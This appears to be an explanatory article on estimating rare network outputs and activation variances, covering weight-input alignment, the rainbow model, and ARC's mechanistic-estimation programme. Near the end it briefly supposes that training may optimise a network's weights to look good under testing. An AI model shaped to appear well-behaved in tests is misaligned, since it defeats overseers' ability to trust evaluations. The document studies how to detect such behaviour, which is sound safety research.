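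One of their methods, called Gaussian Logit Difference, resembles the baseline in which Wu and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the sampled pre-activations of random networks. In a language model, the Gaussian is fitted to the difference between the rare token's logit and the largest of the other logits. Suppose this difference has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2 in a sample of 10,000 inputs. The rare token will almost certainly never have the largest logit in the sample, but under the fitted Gaussian the probability that the difference is above zero is about 3 in 10 million.

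The measured variance already includes the effects of alignment, because the inputs pass through the trained weights. If those weights favour a high-variance direction, the activations in the sample vary more. Measuring the variance this way doesn't require assuming how WᵀW relates to Σ or calculating either matrix. The remaining uncertainty in the variance is mostly sampling error, about 1.4 per cent for a Gaussian and 10,000 inputs. An independence-based estimate of the variance could be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would change a probability this small by orders of magnitude.

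In Wu and Hilton's experiments, activation extrapolation clearly outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then reweights the results to correct for the changed input distribution. Unlike extrapolation, it can produce examples of that output.

Extrapolation still assumes that the rare event belongs to the same smooth distribution as the sampled cases. If one input in a million triggers a separate response in the network, a sample of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The measured variance would then not reflect that response, even though the weights that produce it are available to examine. Measuring activations therefore solves the problem of the weights' alignment with ordinary inputs, but it gives up part of the reason for studying the weights, which is to find rare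 responses that sampling misses.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies traces a measured variance error to alignment between a trained network's weights and the covariance of its inputs. Kuang and Lin ran the pair of estimators needed to test this, but used isotropic inputs and barely trained networks. Wright and colleagues used a network trained on real images but did not run a variance-only estimator on it. The questions they list for further study include the effect of activation covariance and a theory of when the Gaussian approximation applies.

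An experiment to settle the matter could use a network small enough for a laptop:

1. Train several networks on real data, and save each one's weights before, during and after training.
2. Run new inputs from the same data through each saved network. At every layer, measure the input covariance Σ and the variance of each pre-activation.
3. From the measured Σ, calculate the variances in three ways, keeping only its trace, only its diagonal, or the whole matrix.
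4. Repeat the calculation after applying a random rotation to the input side of each weight matrix. This preserves the singular values but removes any systematic orientation towards the data.

Because every layer starts from a measured Σ, errors from earlier layers can't accumulate. The full-covariance calculation is exact for weighted sums, so it should match the measured variances except for sampling error. The gap between the full-covariance and trace-only estimates is the error from ignoring the orientation of the weights. If random rotation removes most of the gap, alignment caused it. For the aligned layer in the four-dimensional example, rotation would lower the true total from 33.5 to 15 on average, while the trace-only estimate would stay at 15. Repeating the comparison on the saved weights would show when during training the gap appeared, and whether the trace-only estimate was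 too low or too high.

In a second run, each estimator would propagate its own statistics from the first layer to the last. Comparing its estimated Σ with the measured Σ at each layer would show how much error the activation functions add and whether later layers increase or reduce it. Covariance propagation with exact formulas would be the most informative case, because all of its error would come from the Gaussian assumption. Running it on the whole data distribution and then on each class separately would show how much of that error comes from the classes forming separate clusters.

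## Estimators that take account of what training did to the weights

The experiment just outlined could show that an estimate is wrong because of how training oriented the weights, but it wouldn't correct the estimate. One way to correct it is to still treat the weights as random, but draw them from a distribution that favours the same directions as training did.

Let w be the weight vector of a random neuron, and let C be the average of wwᵀ. For inputs with covariance Σ, the neuron's average variance is

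E[wᵀΣw] = tr(E[wwᵀ]Σ) = tr(CΣ).

If the weights have no preferred orientation, C is tr(C)/d times the identity matrix, and the formula gives tr(C)·tr(Σ)/d, the independence prediction for one neuron. A learned C keeps the overlap between the two matrices, which changes the results for some of the earlier examples:

| Layer | tr(C)·tr(Σ)/d | tr(CΣ) |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, four neurons, same order | 3.75 | 8.38 |
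| Four inputs, four neurons, reversed order | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons, learned rank-one addition | 1.13 | 3.60 |

*Average variance per neuron.*

For a single layer with m neurons, the natural estimate of C is WᵀW/m. With that estimate, m·tr(CΣ) is just the exact total, tr(WᵀWΣ), so the formula saves work only if C is simpler than the weights. In the last row it is much simpler, a multiple of the identity plus a term along one direction u:

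C = a·I + b·uuᵀ, so tr(CΣ) = a·tr(Σ) + b·uᵀΣu.

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.025, this is 1.1 + 2.5 = 3.6. Mean propagation already computes the trace of Σ, so the only new statistic is the variance of the inputs along u. In a deep network, that variance depends on the variance along some direction in the layer below, and so on back to the input. Tracking one special direction per layer this way should take on the order of n²L² operations, compared with n³L for covariance propagation.

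### The rainbow model

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, model all the layers of a trained network as random draws with learned covariances. But two networks trained from different starting weights have different neurons, so their second layers receive different activations. A covariance matrix for one network's second layer therefore doesn't fit the other's.

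In a wide layer, the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors is a sum over many neurons. If both networks draw their neurons from the same distribution, the law of large numbers makes these dot products nearly equal across the networks. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the two networks' activations differ in approximately this way. The next layer's weights multiply the rotated activations, so they have to rotate too.

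The rainbow model assumes that, given the earlier layers, the neurons of a layer are independent draws from one distribution, and that the earlier layers affect this distribution only by rotating it. In the Gaussian version, a layer's weight matrix is

W = G Ĉ^(1/2),

where the entries of G are independent standard Gaussians and Ĉ is the learned covariance C after the rotation. To draw a new network from the model of a trained one, Guth and colleagues proceed layer by layer:

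1. They draw the first layer's weights using that layer's covariance.
2. They run the training images through the new layer and find the rotation that brings its activations closest to those of the trained network.
3. They rotate the next layer's covariance to match, and draw that layer's weights.
4. They repeat this up to the last hidden layer, then rotate the output weights.

Estimating one particular network's activations doesn't require the rotations, because that network's weights and activations share the same coordinates. Since Wx = G(Ĉ^(1/2)x), the estimator could multiply the inputs by Ĉ^(1/2) and then treat G as a random layer. The transformed inputs have covariance Ĉ^(1/2)ΣĈ^(1/2), whose trace is tr(ĈΣ). If the model were exact, methods for random weights would need only this one extra linear step per layer.

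Guth and colleagues prove that networks drawn from the model all approach the same function as their layers get wider, but the guaranteed rate is slow. If the variances of the activations along their principal components fall as 1/m², where m is the component's rank, the bound on the squared error shrinks with the width to the power −1/6, so halving it takes a layer 64 times as wide. The variances they measured fell more like 1/m, for which the guaranteed rate is zero. The activations of their trained networks still came closer together as width increased.

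### Stretching the initial weights

Most of the evidence for the Gaussian version comes from learned scattering networks. These are image classifiers whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training adjusts only how each layer combines its channels.

To track how a layer's weights changed during training, Guth and colleagues projected each neuron's weights at each stage onto the principal axes of the layer's final weight covariance. For each axis, this gives a vector with one entry per neuron. The vector's length shows how much the weights vary along the axis, and its direction shows how the neurons differ from one another. In a network with seven hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the lengths grew, starting with the leading axes, while the directions changed little. Training therefore mainly stretched the initial random weights along a fixed set of axes. Undoing the stretch approximately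 recovers the initial weights, so G in the formula is close to the network's initial matrix.

Only a few axes were stretched. In a smaller network with layers of width 128, about 30 directions held the learned part of the weights, and removing the rest did not reduce accuracy. In two deeper networks trained on ImageNet, the number of important directions rose with depth from about 10 to about 60.

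These directions also matched the data. In the seven-layer network, the principal components of a layer's input activations captured the variance of its weights almost as efficiently as the weights' own principal components, especially in early layers. Random directions did much worse. The independence prediction is therefore likely to be too low for these layers. As a rough example, if a layer has 512 inputs whose variances along the principal components fall as 1/m, and its average squared weights fall by a factor of e every 30 components, in the same order, then the true variance is 8.7 times the prediction. The random part of real weights would reduce this ratio.

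Guth and colleagues tested the whole model by drawing new weights for all seven hidden layers and measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Network, at the largest width | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Drawn from the model | 85% |
| Drawn from the model, with a retrained classifier | 89% |

The learned covariances seem to carry useful information, since most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83 per cent accuracy. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because Guth and colleagues cite one untrained method that reaches 90 per cent. Resampling also raised the error rate from 8 to 15 per cent, and accuracy is a coarse measure of whether the activations have the right statistics.

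A more direct way to test the Gaussian assumption is to remove the learned stretch and examine the matrix that remains. If that matrix were purely random, nearly all the eigenvalues of its covariance would lie in a known range. The share outside that range was 2 per cent in the second layer, 4 per cent in the fourth and 8 per cent in the sixth, where it could exceed 25 per cent before the stretch was removed. The learned stretch therefore accounts for most of the visible structure, though less completely in deeper layers.

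The Gaussian model fails in narrow networks, and on ImageNet it fails at the widths people use in practice. It also fails for standard convolutional networks, because their learned spatial filters respond to particular frequencies and orientations, and a single Gaussian distribution can't produce such filters. Guth and colleagues suggest using mixtures of Gaussians instead. The weaker claim, that activations in different networks differ only by a rotation, held only partly on ImageNet. In the last few layers of a ResNet-18, the mismatch after rotation was about as large as the activations themselves.

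The model also does not account for earlier layers adapting their activations to a later layer's initial weights, which can happen even if training leaves G unchanged. Guth and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the dependence between trained layers reduces to rotations.

### Errors that a learned covariance can't correct

The expression tr(CΣ) uses only second-order statistics of the weights and the inputs. It can correct a variance estimate, but two layers with the same C and Σ can still have very different activations.

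Suppose two layers receive the same 1,000 independent inputs. Each input is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise +10 or −10, with a variance of 1. In the first layer, every neuron has Gaussian weights of variance 1/1000. In the second, every neuron has a single nonzero weight, +1 or −1, on a randomly chosen input. C is the same for both layers, and tr(CΣ) correctly gives an average variance of 1 for each.

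For the neurons that respond to a single input, an estimator that then treats the pre-activations as Gaussian gives a mean ReLU activation of 0.40, when the true mean is 0.05. It gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that a pre-activation is above 5, when the true probability is 1 in 200. The variance is already correct, so a better estimate of C or Σ would not help. Neurons in trained image classifiers sometimes specialise in this way, and Guth and colleagues cite this to support their finding that the Gaussian model is inadequate on ImageNet.

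### Advice built up during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a description of trained weights that can include more than a covariance. It calls this description an explanation, or advice. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network architecture there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling when it has suitable advice about the weights. More exactly:

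- The advice is no longer than the list of weights, up to a constant factor.
- The estimator takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, again up to a constant factor.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves in that time.
- It is "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Loosely, it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

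Suppose an initial analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average would be 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ until someone supplied a structural reason why the other inputs should also give 1.

Advice that just states the average output would trivially satisfy the first version of the principle. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over contexts. The advice can't depend on the context, so it has to be useful for many questions about the same weights.

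A stronger version of the conjecture, "train and explain", says that a second algorithm can build the advice alongside training in a comparable amount of time. For the layer with a learned rank-one addition, the advice could be the direction u and the strength b. These 1,001 numbers are enough to correct the predicted variance for a layer of a million weights. ARC suggests that advice could also help covariance propagation, by listing which covariances to track when there isn't time to compute them all, or by identifying important third-order correlations.

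The conjecture depends on a distinction between structure and randomness. ARC illustrates it with a circuit that outputs 1 for 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple estimate gives 50 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several parts of the circuit use the same inputs. In the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16, but the true value is 1/8 because both contain x₂. Advice can describe this kind of structure. Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the inputs and, by chance, be 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Advice could then identify the ten inputs, and the estimator would work through the combinations.

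Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, relates this distinction to two measures from computer science, Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random string has high complexity, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. Sophistication counts only the part of the description that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. In the rainbow model's description of a trained layer, sophistication would count C and the rotations but not G, which would be a typical random draw.

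ARC's post on wide random networks makes a similar proposal, in which advice could specify a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This would turn a question about one unusual network into a question about a typical draw from that distribution. ARC says the idea probably doesn't work exactly as stated. If a network begins by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to invert, the useful structure may be in the scrambled result, and a distribution over the weights would miss it.

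Scrambling is also a reason to build the advice during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would not uncover their structure, but a record of how training built them might. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can match any other estimation procedure if it has access to the training history or to the process that selected the weights. If so, they note, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games.

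Winer acknowledges that ARC has no complete account of what counts as structure or how to encode it, and that as of mid-2026 it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

### A network with a trained second layer

ARC has reported the most progress on a network with random weights in its first layer and trained weights in its second. The network has n₀ Gaussian inputs, a very wide hidden layer and one output, which also passes through an activation function. For any second-layer weights v, ARC wants an estimate of the average output that matches sampling on average over the random first layer.

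According to the paper, cumulant propagation probably won't work here. The method drops high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but for some choices of v the largest cumulants are high-order.

A very wide hidden layer can approximate complicated functions of the inputs, so training could make the output's pre-activation close to x₁x₂x₃x₄, the product of four inputs. This product has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, like a standard Gaussian, but its fourth cumulant is 78 instead of 0. After a ReLU, its true mean is 0.20, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.40. An estimator that stopped at the third order would therefore be wrong by about a factor of two, even if it calculated the first three cumulants exactly.

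ARC instead works with the whole function f from the inputs to the final pre-activation. It approximates f by a high-degree polynomial written in terms of Hermite polynomials, which cumulant propagation also uses for activation functions. The degree-1 coefficients form a vector, the degree-2 coefficients a matrix, and the degree-d coefficients a d-dimensional table, or tensor. ARC calls these shin tensors, after the Hebrew letter.

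The cumulants of f are sums of products of these tensors, with every index shared between two of them. For a quadratic function with a linear part b and a symmetric matrix M,

f(x) = bᵀx + xᵀMx − tr(M),

the mean is 0, the variance is |b|² + 2tr(M²), and the third cumulant is 6bᵀMb + 8tr(M³). Functions of higher degree need more terms, and in general the sum is infinite.

The estimator receives the tensors as advice. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the required accuracy, the necessary tensors fit within the advice's permitted length, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. Calculating the sum is harder. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to do it by brute force. Otherwise the estimator has to identify which products are negligible. A product can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it can stretch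 some input by a large factor, so the estimator can drop a product as soon as it reaches a tensor that can't.

As of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on this second problem but had not solved it. ARC also warned that the finished algorithm might be complex enough to run slower than sampling in practice. Even a full solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and an untrained first layer, so it would not address the alignment of a layer's weights with its inputs.

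### Half-spaces with a preferred direction

ARC has also studied weights with a preferred direction in a simpler problem. The task is to find the probability that a random input has a non-negative dot product with all of k given vectors. Each vector defines a half-space, so this is the share of directions that lie in all k half-spaces. Reversing the vectors' signs gives the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network outputs zero.

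In a high-dimensional space, random vectors with no preferred direction are almost perpendicular. The probability that another random vector has a positive dot product with all ten vectors in such a set is close to 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the ten vectors have the same length but share a common direction, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two, the probability is 1 in 11. An estimate that treated them as unrelated would be about 93 times too small.

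ARC has an algorithm that matches sampling for vectors with no preferred direction. It multiplies in one half-space at a time, each time replacing the result with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. ARC believes it has also solved, apart from some details, the case where the vectors are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ. This case includes the ten leaning vectors, and its covariance has the same form as C in the layer with a rank-one addition.

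The solution covers only one special direction, which must also be the direction of the mean. ARC has no general method for an arbitrary covariance matrix, such as the one the rainbow model would give, with its dozens of learned directions. Vectors chosen by a learning algorithm are a separate open problem, and ARC doesn't yet know whether they would need advice.

### The dispute over starting from random networks

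ARC spends much of its effort on random networks, although the networks that matter are trained. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes ARC's earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. A network at initialisation is the base case, and the inductive step would update the advice after each step of gradient descent. Every network starts out random, so a method that can't handle random weights is unlikely to work on trained ones. AIcrowd gives the same reason for using random networks in the estimation contest, and describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal. If the contest used trained networks, entrants could also fit a predictor to thousands of them in advance and do well without analysing how any of them works.

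The induction argument is most convincing if the initial randomness survives training. It did in Guth and colleagues' scattering networks. It can't have survived to the same extent in Kosson and colleagues' language models, where weight decay would have removed most of the initial weights. The updates that replaced them may also look random, but they depend on the training data. The base case is difficult too, because ARC's methods for random networks do worse than sampling when the networks are deep enough.

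A related objection is that the errors left after accounting for the main structure of a trained network may not be close to Gaussian. A network could contain thousands of small, specialised features, each unimportant alone but far from random noise. A Gaussian with a few higher-order corrections would then be the wrong starting point. ARC accepts part of this objection and hopes that advice will identify which high-order departures from a Gaussian matter after training. The Gaussian rainbow model fails on ImageNet, which supports the objection, at least for models that give each layer a single Gaussian distribution.

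A former member of ARC has also questioned whether good explanations can be found at all. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it learned to from its training text, and no analysis of the weights will show why the fact is true. An estimator must therefore accept some regularities as given. If it accepts too many, "the model behaves well in tests" could become one of them, and the analysis would add nothing to testing. If it accepts too few, the search for explanations could be wasted on deriving connections that the network never learned.

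ARC's answer in 2026 is to separate the data from the network. According to Winer, it is acceptable to learn about the data from samples because nature's parameters were not optimised to mislead, whereas training may have optimised the network's weights to look good. In his simplest example, the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. He uses the samples only to estimate the mean and calculates everything else. This method estimates the probability that an input exceeds a threshold three standard deviations above the mean with about one sixty-ninth of the mean squared error of counting the samples that exceed it. For the variance formula, the same approach means measuring the input covariance from data and deriving everything else from the weights. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan.

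*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) also responds to the worry about wasted effort. The advice has to capture all the structure that training put into the network, but not every detail of its behaviour. Algorithms would recover the unstructured details gradually by using more computation, so nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. This makes the goal clearer but also more ambitious, because the advice can't leave out any learned structure that affects the answer.

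Christiano divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind, although they tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving. The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so gradient descent could do both. He thinks this is less likely than not.

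ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Its *AlgoZoo* collection contains recurrent networks and transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.
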